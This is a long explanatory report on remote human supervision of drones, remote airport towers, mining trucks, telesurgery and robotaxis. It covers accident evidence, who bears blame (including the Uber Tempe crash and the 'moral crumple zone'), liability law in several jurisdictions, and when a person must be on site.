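Early drones crashed far more often than crewed aircraft. In the five years to 2005, the Air Force lost 14.2 Predators per 100,000 flying hours, compared with 3.0 U-2 spy planes and 1.6 A-10 attack aircraft, Tvaryanas and Thompson reported in 2008. The record had improved by about 2011, when drones had 3.8 Class A accidents per 100,000 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The magazine quoted an Air Force analyst as saying that this was lower than the F-16 fighter's rate.

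In 2023, drones still had about two and a half times the Class A accident rate of crewed aircraft, with 2.91 accidents per 100,000 flight hours compared with 1.18, according to Air Force Times' *Air Force's costliest accidents, maintainer injuries rose in 2023* (2024). The drone rate was the highest since 2016, when it was 3.58.

The pilot's absence may not explain the whole gap. The drones were also newer, and new types of aircraft tend to have more accidents while crews and engineers learn their weaknesses. A statistical comparison that took this into account looked at the Reaper, the Predator's larger successor, and six crewed Air Force aircraft. It found no significant difference in how their Class A accident rates changed as the aircraft matured.

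The aircraft also differ in design and use. Drones cost less, so there is less reason to fit them with expensive backup systems. Commanders can send a drone somewhere they would not risk a crew, or let one crash when an onboard pilot would have tried to save it. Even a comparison with the F-16 is only partly fair, because fighters perform violent manoeuvres that Predators do not.

Counting accidents per flying hour may make drones look safer than they are, because long flights have fewer take-offs and landings per hour, and those are dangerous parts of any flight. The Congressional Budget Office's *Usage Patterns and Costs of Unmanned Aerial Systems* compared three types of drone with six crewed aircraft that do similar surveillance work. The drones flew about twice as many hours a year because each flight lasted longer, yet they were destroyed at a considerably higher rate. As an illustration,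 if each drone flight lasted 20 hours and each crewed flight five, the accident rates for 2023 would mean one serious accident in about 1,700 drone flights and one in about 17,000 crewed flights.

Accident investigations give a rough idea of how much remote crews contributed. In a 2004 review of military drone accidents, Kevin Williams of the US Federal Aviation Administration found that human factors played a part in 21% to 68% of them, depending on the type of aircraft. For most types, mechanical and electrical failures were a more common cause. A 2014 Washington Post investigation found that crews had lost or had trouble with their link to the aircraft in more than a quarter of the worst crashes.

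Neither figure measures the effect of distance. Pilots on board make mistakes too, and a lost link may result from a failure that would have brought the aircraft down anyway. Lost links are still the clearest disadvantage of remote piloting, because a pilot on board does not need a link to control the aircraft.

Drone operations also needed people on site. For many years, a crew near the runway flew the Predator and Reaper during take-off and landing, because the satellite delay was too long for a remote crew to land them. The Air Force used remote crews, who might be in Nevada, for the long middle of the flight, when a second's delay matters least. Mechanics also stayed at the airfield.

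### Airport towers and mines

Air traffic controllers have worked remotely since 2015, when a centre in Sundsvall, Sweden, took over the tower at Örnsköldsvik, more than 100 km away. London City Airport followed in 2021. Cameras on a mast replace the view from the window, and the controllers still speak to pilots by radio.

In a German field test, Norbert Fürstenau and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center had controllers watch the same test aircraft at the same time, some from an ordinary tower and others on screens at a remote desk. Those at the remote desk were worse at telling its manoeuvres apart. Such side-by-side comparisons are rare, and this one confirms that controllers can miss details on a screen that they would see through a window. Newer cameras are sharper, and remote towers can provide zoom, night vision and a label on each aircraft, so controllers using them may not have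 the same difficulty.

Accident records are weak evidence of whether the deficit matters. Collisions at quiet airports are so rare that a decade of remote operation could not reveal a modest change in risk. The controller is also only one of several people who keep an aircraft safe. If a remote controller makes a mistake, the pilots are still on board and can look out of the window and break off a landing. A driverless taxi has no driver on board to provide that check.

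Mines are a closer match for robotaxis because their trucks drive themselves. At Rio Tinto's iron ore mines in Western Australia, staff in Perth, about 1,500 km away, supervise driverless trucks that carry ore along mapped routes. The company controls who may enter the area, and other vehicles there carry equipment that sends their location to the trucks. People at the mines still drive many of the other machines and go out to trucks that have stopped.

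Rio Tinto has reported no injuries attributable to its driverless trucks. That is encouraging, but injuries would probably have fallen even if the trucks had crashed as often as before, because there is nobody in the cab to injure. A better test would compare collisions per hour for trucks with and without drivers on similar roads.

In 2014 a driverless truck at BHP's Jimblebar mine, also in Western Australia, collided with a water cart driven by a person. Sharing the road with people was the difficult part, even on a private site with controlled access.

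### What the successes had in common

Remote surgery has the best evidence of success, but conditions in the Chinese trial differ from those of a large robotaxi fleet in almost every respect.

| | Chinese telesurgery trial | Waymo's remote assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Two kinds of planned operation on selected patients | Whatever a vehicle meets on a public road |
| Connection | Dedicated lines, inspected before each operation | Public mobile networks |
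| Workload | One patient at a time | About 43 vehicles per assistant on duty |
| Preparation | The surgeon studied the patient beforehand | The assistant joins when a question arrives |
| Local backup | A surgeon and a second console in the room | Usually nobody in the driver's seat; roadside staff travel to the vehicle |

Each surgeon had also completed more than 500 robotic operations before taking part, so they were already experts at the task and only had to do it from further away. By contrast, a remote assistant may be an experienced driver, but interpreting an unfamiliar scene from a vehicle's cameras is a different skill from driving.

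Robotaxis need less from their remote staff, because the software drives and a parked vehicle can wait for an answer. A public network and a shared pool of staff may be adequate for that. The telesurgery trial does not show that remote work is safe when a robotaxi is in moving traffic, or when a remote driver has taken over because the software could not cope.

Experience at the mines suggests that one person can supervise more vehicles if the company has more control over where they operate. Mine supervisors look after many trucks at once, but the routes are known and few outsiders are present. A robotaxi company that wants the same number of vehicles per supervisor on public roads has to manage without that control.

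A delivery drone has a fairly narrow task, but it can't stop in mid-air for long, and there is usually nobody below who could take over. A household robot usually has a person nearby, but that person may be a child or someone frail, and is unlikely to know how to free a jammed arm. Someone nearby is a useful backup only if they can take over, as the bedside surgeon in São Paulo could.

Local backup is the hardest condition for a large fleet to meet because it requires trained people near every machine. It is also the one condition that more bandwidth or better cameras cannot replace. For example, they would not have let a remote operator move the disabled Waymo car that blocked an ambulance in San Francisco.

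## Who answers for harm done by a remotely supervised machine?

After the bedside surgeon in São Paulo took over from a disconnected console, it was clear who was operating. When a robotaxi acts on a remote assistant's answer, it is much less clear who is accountable, meaning who must explain the decision and bear its legal or professional consequences.

### What fair blame requires

It is unfair to blame people for harm they could not have prevented. Philosophers usually hold a person morally responsible for harm only if the person's actions contributed to it and the person understood the situation well enough (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026, *Don't blame me*).

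*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) lists four conditions for effective oversight, which also work fairly well as a test for blame. The overseer must have an action available that would avert the risk, and must know that the risk is imminent and which action would avert it. The overseer must also be able to carry out that action, and must want to.

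A remote supervisor's responsibility for harm depends mostly on whether they had the authority to act, adequate information and enough time. Whoever judges the case afterwards also needs a record of who did what.

Remote supervision can weaken all of these. A Waymo assistant has no authority to start an exchange, so if a car heads for a cyclist without sending a question, no assistant can stop it. A Tesla operator who has taken control of a car has far more authority, and so has more to answer for.

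A remote assistant learns about the scene from a compressed picture and a prompt. If the prompt directs attention to the wrong part of the scene, the people who wrote it are partly responsible for the error. Assistants can be short of time even when the car is safely parked, because Waymo measures how long they take as well as whether they are right. The company owns the records, and an injured pedestrian may not know that a remote assistant was involved.

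People are not good judges of their own responsibility either. Faas and colleagues had 274 people oversee a simulated delivery drone through ten emergencies. Participants had up to seven seconds to choose one of six actions or reject them all. For some groups, the software greyed out all but four, two or one of the actions. In the last emergency, every action led to a crash.

Participants with only one available action felt less responsible for a crash than those with two, four or six, but the researchers found no significant difference among the latter three groups. A yes-or-no prompt leaves two options, so a remote assistant may feel fully responsible for the answer even though somebody else chose the question. Nobody could have saved the drone in the last emergency, yet people with a choice felt more responsible than people without one.

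The participants were not trained drone operators and had nothing real at stake, so professionals might judge themselves differently. Still, an assistant's sense of guilt is weak evidence that they were at fault.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) argues that when an automated system fails, the nearest operator can take the blame despite having had little power to prevent the failure. Elish compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation.

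One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. Operators shut off pumps that were helping to cool the reactor, and early headlines blamed human error. But the control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level in a crucial tank, and the operators relied on a misleading reading. Managers had also kept the reactor running for weeks despite a clogged pipe.

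Another case is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots put the aircraft into a stall and did not recover. News reports focused on the pilots' confusion. Airbus already knew these sensors could ice up and had begun to replace them, but this aircraft still had the old ones.

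Elish points out that certification rules encourage this sort of blame. Under these rules, an autopilot works correctly if it gives the pilot the specified time to take over, whether or not people can take over well in that time. A robotaxi company could similarly reason that its software requested help and followed the answer, so only the remote assistant failed.

Operators do not always get the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish thinks this was partly because the accidents became public only after months of inquiries, by which time blame had already fallen on the manufacturer.

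Operators in a moral crumple zone can still be partly at fault. The Air France pilots had enough information to recover from the stall. Elish accepts that their actions contributed to the crash, but she objects to treating their mistakes as the whole explanation.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

Elish also discussed the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, but wrote before investigators published their final findings, which allow a harder test of the idea.

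On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at 45 mph with one employee, Rafaela Vasquez, in the driver's seat. Elaine Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across the road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path, according to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. By the time it determined that a crash was imminent, it was designed to rely on the operator rather than brake hard. Vasquez was looking down until about one second before impact.

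Vasquez had the authority to act, with a steering wheel and a brake pedal in reach. She also had the information, since NTSB investigators found that the streetlights were bright enough and that nothing blocked the view of Herzberg during those 5.6 seconds.

Whether the driver had time to respond is more debatable. The Arizona State Law Journal's *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably be expected to respond instantly, since the car did not alert the driver. But an attentive driver would not have had to respond instantly, because Herzberg was about 107 metres away when the software detected her. A driver who braked after one second, decelerating at 7 m/s², would have stopped in about 49 metres. The NTSB also concluded that an attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash or made it less severe.

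Investigators had unusually good records. Vasquez told them she had been using the car's tablet, but its data showed no interaction near the time of the crash. A streaming service's records showed a television programme playing on her account throughout the trip. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports that her lawyers later said the programme was playing on a phone on the passenger seat while she looked at a work messaging app on another phone. The NTSB concluded that her personal phone had distracted her.

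Vasquez therefore had much more control than the word "barely" suggests, and she deserved some of the blame. But Uber had made a lapse like this likely.

The company originally put two people in each test car. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars. It also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the cars, without fully replacing it. It had no safety manager whose only job was to assess the risks of testing on public roads.

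Uber knew that operators used their phones. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them, retrained nine and dismissed nine. Cameras in the cars recorded every operator, but managers seldom checked the videos unless someone reported a problem. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's videos, although she had driven the same route in autonomous mode 73 times.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

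The criminal cases were far more one-sided, as prosecutors charged Vasquez but not Uber. The local prosecutor's office had worked with Uber, so it passed the decision on charges to Polk, another county's attorney (Polk, 2019). Polk found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company (Fortune, 2019). Uber settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

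Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone" fits the prosecution better than the crash, because Vasquez could have prevented Herzberg's death. Prosecutors charged only her, although she had no say over whether the car had a second operator or how its braking software worked.

The case against a remote assistant would usually be weaker. An assistant who joined when the software first detected Herzberg would have had 5.6 seconds before the crash, less time than people in Lu and colleagues' experiment needed just to work out where the surrounding cars were.

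### Does blame keep people attentive?

A serious objection to moving all blame from workers to companies is that some people would probably watch less carefully if nobody could be punished for failing to watch. The prosecutor in the Tempe case told the judge that Vasquez had "one job and one job only".

Deterrence works best on deliberate choices. The threat of dismissal gives an operator a reason not to play a television programme at work. It is less effective at keeping their mind from wandering, and participants in Mackworth's vigilance experiments did no better when he urged them to be especially attentive.

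Even for deliberate choices, the likelihood of getting caught matters. Uber dismissed operators for using phones but rarely checked whether they did. After the crash, the company put a second operator back in each car and limited time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift. It also installed cameras that alert the operator and a supervisor when the operator looks away from the road. These changes probably do more to keep operators attentive than a conviction five years after the crash.

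Punishment can also make people hide mistakes. Interiano told Senator Markey that Aurora forbids retaliation against staff who report fatigue or safety concerns. Waymo imposes "instant decertification for mistakes", and an agent must retrain before returning to live work. Decertification removes someone who may not be competent, but it gives agents a reason to keep quiet about errors nobody else has noticed.

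A sensible policy would treat recklessness differently from an honest mistake, as many airlines try to do. A remote assistant who watches television during a request deserves discipline, but one who misreads a blurred picture should be able to report the mistake without losing pay.

Companies need incentives too. Koopman writes that a human driver who broke the rules around school buses dozens of times would probably have lost their licence, whereas Waymo faced no visible penalty from state regulators. He suggests a scheme like the points system for human drivers, with repeated violations forcing a company to suspend some or all of its service. That would put pressure on the people who decide how many assistants to hire and when the software is ready.

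### Can oversight rules make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) argues that laws requiring human oversight can weaken accountability. Green surveyed 41 such policies and found that they rest on the assumption that people can oversee algorithms well, although the evidence suggests that people usually can't. The policies make flawed systems look acceptable without fixing them, and they let agencies and vendors blame the frontline worker when something goes wrong.

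Green was writing about government decisions, such as those in courts and welfare offices, but the argument also applies to remotely supervised machines. A regulator might approve a robotaxi service partly because remote staff are available, without asking how often they catch a dangerous mistake. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes relying on a person as quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in US government.

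Defenders of oversight can reply that the rules are too weak, and that the law should require companies to show that their overseers meet conditions like those Sterz and colleagues describe. Faas and colleagues report that Sterz and colleagues also argue that an overseer with only meaningless choices should not be enough to satisfy the EU's AI Act.

This reply is only partly convincing. In Faas and colleagues' experiment, restricting people's options improved their decisions only when the software left a single option, which was the right one in every emergency but the last. So a company that gave its staff more freedom in order to make them properly responsible could end up with more crashes.

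A better reply is that people help physical machines in useful ways that an algorithm for welfare claims may not need. Somebody has to help a stranded car, even if that person is bad at spotting rare dangers. In a letter to NHTSA, Markey (2026) accepts that remote assistance is not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup.

Green proposes shifting the burden to institutions rather than simply removing people. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm, show evidence that any human oversight works, and win public approval before adopting it.

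The NTSB recommended something similar for test vehicles after the Tempe crash. It wanted Arizona to require companies to submit a plan for managing inattentive operators, and to have experts evaluate the plan before granting a permit. Arizona had not changed its requirements when the NTSB published its report in November 2019. The NTSB also asked NHTSA to require safety reports from companies and evaluate them. According to Koopman, the NTSB rated NHTSA's response unacceptable.

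The right lesson from Green for embodied AI seems to be that a regulator can require remote staff, but should not count their presence as evidence of safety until the company has tested which problems they catch.

### What the law says now

Legal systems differ on who is responsible when a remote adviser, someone who advises a vehicle but does not drive it, makes a mistake. The table gives the usual position when the mistake injures a person outside the vehicle.

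| Law | Who is responsible for oversight | Who is liable for the adviser's error |
|---|---|---|
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | A licensed operator, if nobody on board is responsible for the vehicle | The vehicle's insurer pays, and may recover the money from whoever was at fault |
| German Road Traffic Act | A technical supervisor, for whom the vehicle's keeper must provide | The keeper pays even if nobody was at fault; a negligent supervisor is also liable |
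| California | The company that holds the permit | Usually the company, if the victim proves negligence or a defective product |
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | The system's provider and the organisation that uses it | National law decides, because the Act gives victims no right to compensation |

In the UK, a victim can claim from the insurer without first proving who was to blame. This right comes from a 2018 law that the 2024 Act builds on. Regulators can separately fine the licensed operator or withdraw its licence. The government has planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

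The UK Act also makes the difference between monitoring and assistance legally important. A vehicle does not count as travelling autonomously if someone is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately in the driving. A company that relies on a remote person to catch the software's mistakes in real time therefore cannot treat the vehicle as self-driving. The Act protects a responsible person inside the vehicle, but not a remote adviser, from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself.

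In Germany the keeper is usually the company that runs the vehicle, and it must take out insurance that also covers the technical supervisor. A victim who seeks damages from the supervisor personally has to prove negligence. But under the remote-driving ordinance, a person who drives the vehicle remotely counts as its driver. German law presumes that a driver was at fault unless the driver shows otherwise, so the same employee could face a heavier burden after switching from advising the vehicle to steering it.

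Holding a remote driver liable for harm is reasonable in principle, since the driver controls the vehicle. But the driver may lose control because of a bad connection. In 2023 the Law Commission of England and Wales, which advises the UK government on legal reform, recommended that remote drivers not be liable for problems beyond their control, such as a failed connection.

California has no special rule for compensating victims of a remote adviser's error. Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a victim would normally sue the company. Proving the case could be difficult if only the company knows what the adviser saw. When a driverless car broke a traffic law, police used to have no driver to ticket. Since July 2026, they have been able to issue a notice to the company, which must pass it on to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can then act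 against the company's permit.

In March 2026, the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that the US has no federal standards for remote assistance. Neither Markey's letter to NHTSA nor the office's report included a draft of the bill he had promised. It is unclear whether he has since introduced one, so the promise has not yet settled who would be liable.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, avoid relying on it too much, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems* (2025) points out that what this means in practice is contentious.

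The EU has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of how they are used, such as in recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, such as medical devices. Authorities will be able to fine companies that breach the duties up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company.

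Most of the EU AI Act, including Articles 14 and 26, does not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which have their own EU approval rules. The European Commission has to take the Act's design requirements into account when it writes new rules for those products. So a surgical robot may come under the Act's oversight duties in 2028, while vehicle rules and national law govern robotaxis.

Germany's keeper rule and the UK's insurance rule both get an injured person paid without a long dispute about the assistant. Whether the assistant deserves discipline and whether the company designed the job badly must be decided separately, and a quick payment can make it less likely that anyone investigates those questions.

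### Assistants in another country

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. They need a Philippine driving licence, good English and a clean driving record, and Waymo trains them on the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Contractors help supervise them, and all remote assistants retrain every six months. Only staff in the US handle collisions and other complex emergencies.

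Markey's office objects that a foreign licence is no substitute for a US one, because road rules differ. No other company in the inquiry relies on many staff without US licences. Motional has a few, who cannot get licences because of physical disabilities.

Waymo again argues that its assistants never drive and that its cars can reject unsafe suggestions. A wrong answer can still matter, but basing assistants in the US does not guarantee right answers, since the assistant who gave the wrong one in the Austin school bus case was in Michigan. A US licence is not a very precise test either, because each state sets its own exam and a driver licensed in Michigan has not taken the Texas one. Testing every assistant on the rules of the city they serve would address Markey's concern more directly.

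Jurisdiction problems are harder to fix with training. Someone injured in Texas can sue Waymo in the US wherever the remote assistant was sitting. Waymo might argue that an outside company employed the assistant, but its statement that it directly supervises the work would weaken that argument. Prosecutors who wanted to charge an assistant in Manila would have to request extradition, and lawyers could not simply order a witness there to appear in a Texas court.

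For this reason, the Law Commission recommended prohibiting remote driving from abroad until countries have suitable agreements. The case for prohibiting advice from abroad is weaker, because the adviser does not control the vehicle and the company remains within reach of domestic courts. Being abroad might even protect the adviser from becoming a "moral crumple zone", a person blamed in court for a failure they had little control over. But they could still lose their job, and investigators might be unable to question the person who best knows what happened.

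Markey's office also worries that foreign data protection and cybersecurity laws might apply to overseas centres. Waymo encrypts the connection and bans personal devices from the operations floor. These useful safeguards don't determine which country's authorities could inspect the centre or demand its records.

### Records that make a decision reviewable

An investigator can judge a remote assistant's decision fairly only by reconstructing the information the assistant had. The car's own footage is not enough, because it may clearly show a stop arm that was blurred on the assistant's screen.

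| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The picture on the assistant's screen, including labels and warnings | Whether the assistant could have seen the danger |
| Delay, lost video and picture quality | Whether the scene had changed or the link hid something |
| The exact prompt and the possible replies | Whether the question was clear and a safe answer was available |
| The reply, and the times when the request arrived, the assistant opened it and the vehicle received the answer | Whether the assistant had enough time, and whether the answer was late |
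| What the software detected, and what it did with the reply | Whether the vehicle should have rejected the advice |
| The assistant's shift, workload and training, and the number of waiting requests | Whether the company had made a mistake more likely |

The times are useful only if the clocks in the vehicle and the operations centre agree. A half-second error could make an answer appear to come before the event it should have taken into account.

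Companies already keep some records of remote supervision. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle. Aurora starts recording when a specialist opens its remote assistance tool, and links the session to that specialist's user account. Tesla logs all remote actions and audits selected sessions every week, and Zoox records everything its staff enter. None of them told Senator Markey that it saves an exact copy of what the remote worker saw, although Aurora's session recordings might include one.

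German law comes closer to the full list. The keeper of a driverless vehicle must store data when a technical supervisor intervenes, or when the vehicle has an accident or a near miss. The data include the delay and bandwidth of the connection, the commands sent from outside, and the times when the supervisor approved a manoeuvre. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act will require organisations using high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months. That may be too short if an injured person takes a year to find a lawyer.

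Even if a company keeps records, the victim may not be able to see them. New EU product liability rules, which cover software, apply to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. If a company fails to disclose evidence when a court orders it to, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to prove otherwise. This gives companies a good reason to hand over their records, at least in cases about defective products.

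Detailed logs can also make blame less fair if they cover only the worker. A log that links a wrong answer to a user account identifies the worker within seconds. Finding out who approved the prompt, or who decided to understaff the night shift, may take months unless the company has to record those decisions too.

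## When should a person be required on site?

A person on site may notice something the sensors miss, act sooner than a remote supervisor could, or do physical work that can't be done remotely. The same person can't always do all three. A safety driver who can brake within a second may not know first aid, and a technician sent to tow the car arrives too late to brake.

### What only someone nearby can do

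A crash in San Francisco in October 2023 shows why direct perception matters. A car knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, which hit her and stopped. The robotaxi's software had not detected that she was underneath, so the robotaxi tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Anyone standing beside it would have known not to move it. Pulling over is a robotaxi's usual way to reach a minimal risk condition, but here it injured her further.

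Someone in the driver's seat can also brake without waiting for a network, and an attentive driver already knows the scene. Such a driver can therefore respond in time in many, but not all, of the emergencies where a remote assistant would be too late.

On 23 January 2026, at about 8:30 am, a Waymo car with nobody inside was driving at 17 mph in a 25 mph zone near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. A nine-year-old girl got out of a car queuing in the opposite lane, came out from behind a large Chevrolet and crossed quickly in front of the Waymo car. It braked but hit her, according to preliminary findings in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries.

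A driver in the car might have done no better. Waymo said its car had slowed to under 6 mph before it hit her, and estimated from its own model that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The estimate leaves open whether a careful driver would have been going more slowly past a queue of cars outside a school.

The remote agent in Michigan called 911 and directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police came. From about 2,000 miles away, the agent could do little more. Waymo had nobody at the scene to check the girl for a head injury or keep other children out of the road. Other adults were presumably there to help outside a school at that hour, but on another street at midnight there might be none.

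Most of the physical work is more mundane, such as waking a passenger. *Robotaxi Riders Are Falling Asleep, Sparking Frantic 911 Calls* (Carlson and Lung, 2026) describes how Ditto Kasendar fell asleep in a Waymo car during a six-minute trip in Los Angeles. A remote assistant repeatedly tried to wake him through the speakers, then called 911. He woke nearly an hour after the trip ended, when firefighters opened the door. Austin recorded 99 such calls, which emergency crews call "sleepers", in Waymo's first nine months there, or about one every three days.

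When a passenger in a driverless taxi appears to be asleep, a remote assistant can look through the cabin camera and talk, but cannot tell a deep sleep from an overdose if the passenger doesn't reply. Calling 911 is then the right decision, and company protocols often require it. But firefighters have to treat each call as a possible medical emergency, so the public pays for a check that a taxi driver would have done in seconds by shaking the passenger's shoulder.

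Police also do some of the on-site work. *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026) describes a case in which Waymo disabled a car and called the police because two 15-year-olds inside were allegedly drinking and firing toy guns out of it. Robotaxi companies also pay nearby gig workers to close doors that passengers leave open.

Rudin and colleagues conclude that remote operations centres "complement—but do not replace—local teams". Local teams recover and maintain vehicles, deal with local organisations and know the area. If a company employs too few local staff, it still needs someone on site, and the work may fall to others, such as firefighters.

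### Robotaxis and heavy trucks

California requires a company to test its vehicles with a driver in the seat, then without one, before it can offer a commercial service. These tests must cover at least 100,000 miles for a robotaxi and 1,000,000 for a heavy truck, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The company must also submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk.

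The mileage alone is weak evidence that a vehicle no longer needs a driver. US drivers have roughly one police-reported injury crash per two million miles. If a vehicle covers a number of miles without an injury crash, the highest rate still plausible at 95% confidence is about

3 ÷ miles driven.

After self-driving cars have driven 100,000 miles without an injury, their true injury rate could still be as high as one per 33,000 miles, or about 60 times the human rate. After 1,000,000 miles, it could still be as high as six times the human rate. A test driver was on board for some of those miles and may have prevented crashes. The decision whether to require a person on board therefore has to rest mainly on the safety case.

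California also no longer requires companies to report every time a test driver switches the software off, only when the driver does so in response to a system failure. The California DMV made the change because it found that the old figures, which included routine and precautionary takeovers, gave little insight into safety. That criticism is fair, but the new rule could leave out some of the best evidence that a driver is still needed, because a company might not count a takeover just before a confident error as a system failure.

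Heavy trucks have caused a bigger political fight. The Teamsters, a union that represents many US truck drivers, want a person in every automated truck. The governors of California and Colorado have each twice vetoed bills that would require this, and similar bills failed in four states in 2025, according to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026). Alaska's House passed one unanimously, but it stalled in the state Senate. There is no federal framework. In August 2026, the union's California branch sued over California's new rules.

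Neither side has offered much evidence about safety. In his veto message, reproduced in the California Air Resources Board's *Assembly Bill 2286 (Aguiar-Curry, Cecilia), Autonomous Vehicles (Vetoed)* (2024), Governor Gavin Newsom noted that 35 jurisdictions already allowed testing of autonomous trucks. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, argued that requiring a person on board could hold back technology that might make roads safer, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. The Teamsters (2026), who also have an interest in protecting their members' jobs, cite a poll in which four in five California voters wanted a human safety operator on board. The poll can show that people are worried, but not whether an operator prevents crashes.

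California instead limits where driverless heavy trucks can go. They may use local roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less only on a direct route between places such as depots and fuelling stations. The department's reason is that residential streets, school zones and city centres are complex. The rules also bar automated vehicles from carrying hazardous materials that need a warning placard. These limits keep trucks away from many of the places where someone on board would be most useful.

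### Trains, ships, reactors, aircraft and clinics

Other regulators have had to decide how far people can be from the work they supervise.

| Field | Position | Evidence or reason |
|---|---|---|
| US trains | A 2024 rule requires two crew members on most trains, with exceptions | Studies of crews' tasks, and individual accidents |
| Autonomous cargo ships | The International Maritime Organization (IMO) wants a human master for every ship, who may be ashore | Expert agreement, with a voluntary code first to gather experience |
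| US nuclear reactors | A licensed operator must be at the controls of a conventional reactor while it runs | Lessons from Three Mile Island, and simulator tests for some new designs |
| European airliners | Two pilots stay at the controls, apart from short breaks | Research has not shown that one is as safe |
| US Medicare | A doctor can directly supervise many services by live video | No evidence of harm during the pandemic, and better access to care |

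The evidence for requiring a person on site can be weak, as the train rule shows. In 2016 the Federal Railroad Administration said it had no conclusive statistics on whether trains with one crew member were less safe, and in 2019 it dropped an earlier proposal. Its 2024 rule relied more on the second crew member's tasks, such as walking along a stopped train to find the fault or separating wagons that block a crossing.

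Supporters of the two-person crew rule often cite Lac-Mégantic in Quebec, where a parked oil train with a one-person crew ran away in 2013 and killed 47 people. But Canadian investigators could not conclude that a second crew member would have prevented the accident. The case for a second person is therefore more convincing for physical work than for catching mistakes.

A ship may be days from help. Members of the International Maritime Organization (IMO) have agreed on the principle that a master ashore must have the means to intervene when necessary. A master ashore can change the ship's course but cannot put out an engine-room fire, so a ship with no crew must be able to fight fires by itself. The IMO's timetable called for a voluntary code for autonomous ships in May 2026 and a mandatory one that takes effect in 2032.

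US nuclear regulators have allowed fewer operators when a reactor's design leaves them less to do. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved a plan by the company NuScale for three licensed operators to run up to 12 small reactors from one control room. The reactors can shut down and cool themselves without human action. The operators would still work at the plant, so the approval supports using a smaller staff but provides little evidence about whether that staff could work remotely.

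In 2025 the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) finished studying whether one airline pilot could fly the cruise while the other rested. It concluded that researchers had not sufficiently shown this to be as safe as having both at the controls of today's aircraft. Its concerns included that the resting pilot might wake too groggy to help and that nobody might notice if the flying pilot fell ill. Both pilots would be on board throughout, so a rule has to specify how ready the second person must be as well as how far away they may be.

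Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, pays for some services only if a doctor directly supervises the staff who provide them. Before the pandemic, the doctor had to be in the same suite of offices. Medicare allowed supervision by live video during the pandemic and made this permanent for most of these services from January 2026, but it excluded many surgical procedures, where a patient's condition can change quickly. When the doctor supervises by video, trained staff are still in the room with the patient.

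These decisions depend heavily on which side has to prove its case. EASA wanted proof that removing a pilot from the controls was safe, while the governors who vetoed the truck bills in effect wanted proof that a driver was necessary. Serious accidents are too rare to provide either proof quickly, so the side that has to supply it usually loses. It seems fairer to ask the company for the proof when removing a person could kill someone who never accepted the risk.

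### Which remote jobs are appropriate?

In *What Is Worse than a Back-Seat Driver?*, a review of research on remote vehicle operation, Bogg, Birrell and colleagues (2026) focus on when remote operation is appropriate rather than whether it is technically possible. They criticise the assumption that a remote operator can easily replace a standby driver or safety officer in the vehicle. They argue that remote operators have a fundamentally different task, with communication delays, divided attention, poorer situation awareness and less chance to intervene in time.

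Bogg and colleagues match these weaknesses to the jobs that companies propose for remote staff, and discuss which ones the industry should develop, constrain or avoid. Some commercial plans would have one person supervise more than 30 vehicles, six times the number that Coventry University recommended after its monitoring experiment. Bogg and colleagues also work at Coventry, so the two sources are not independent.

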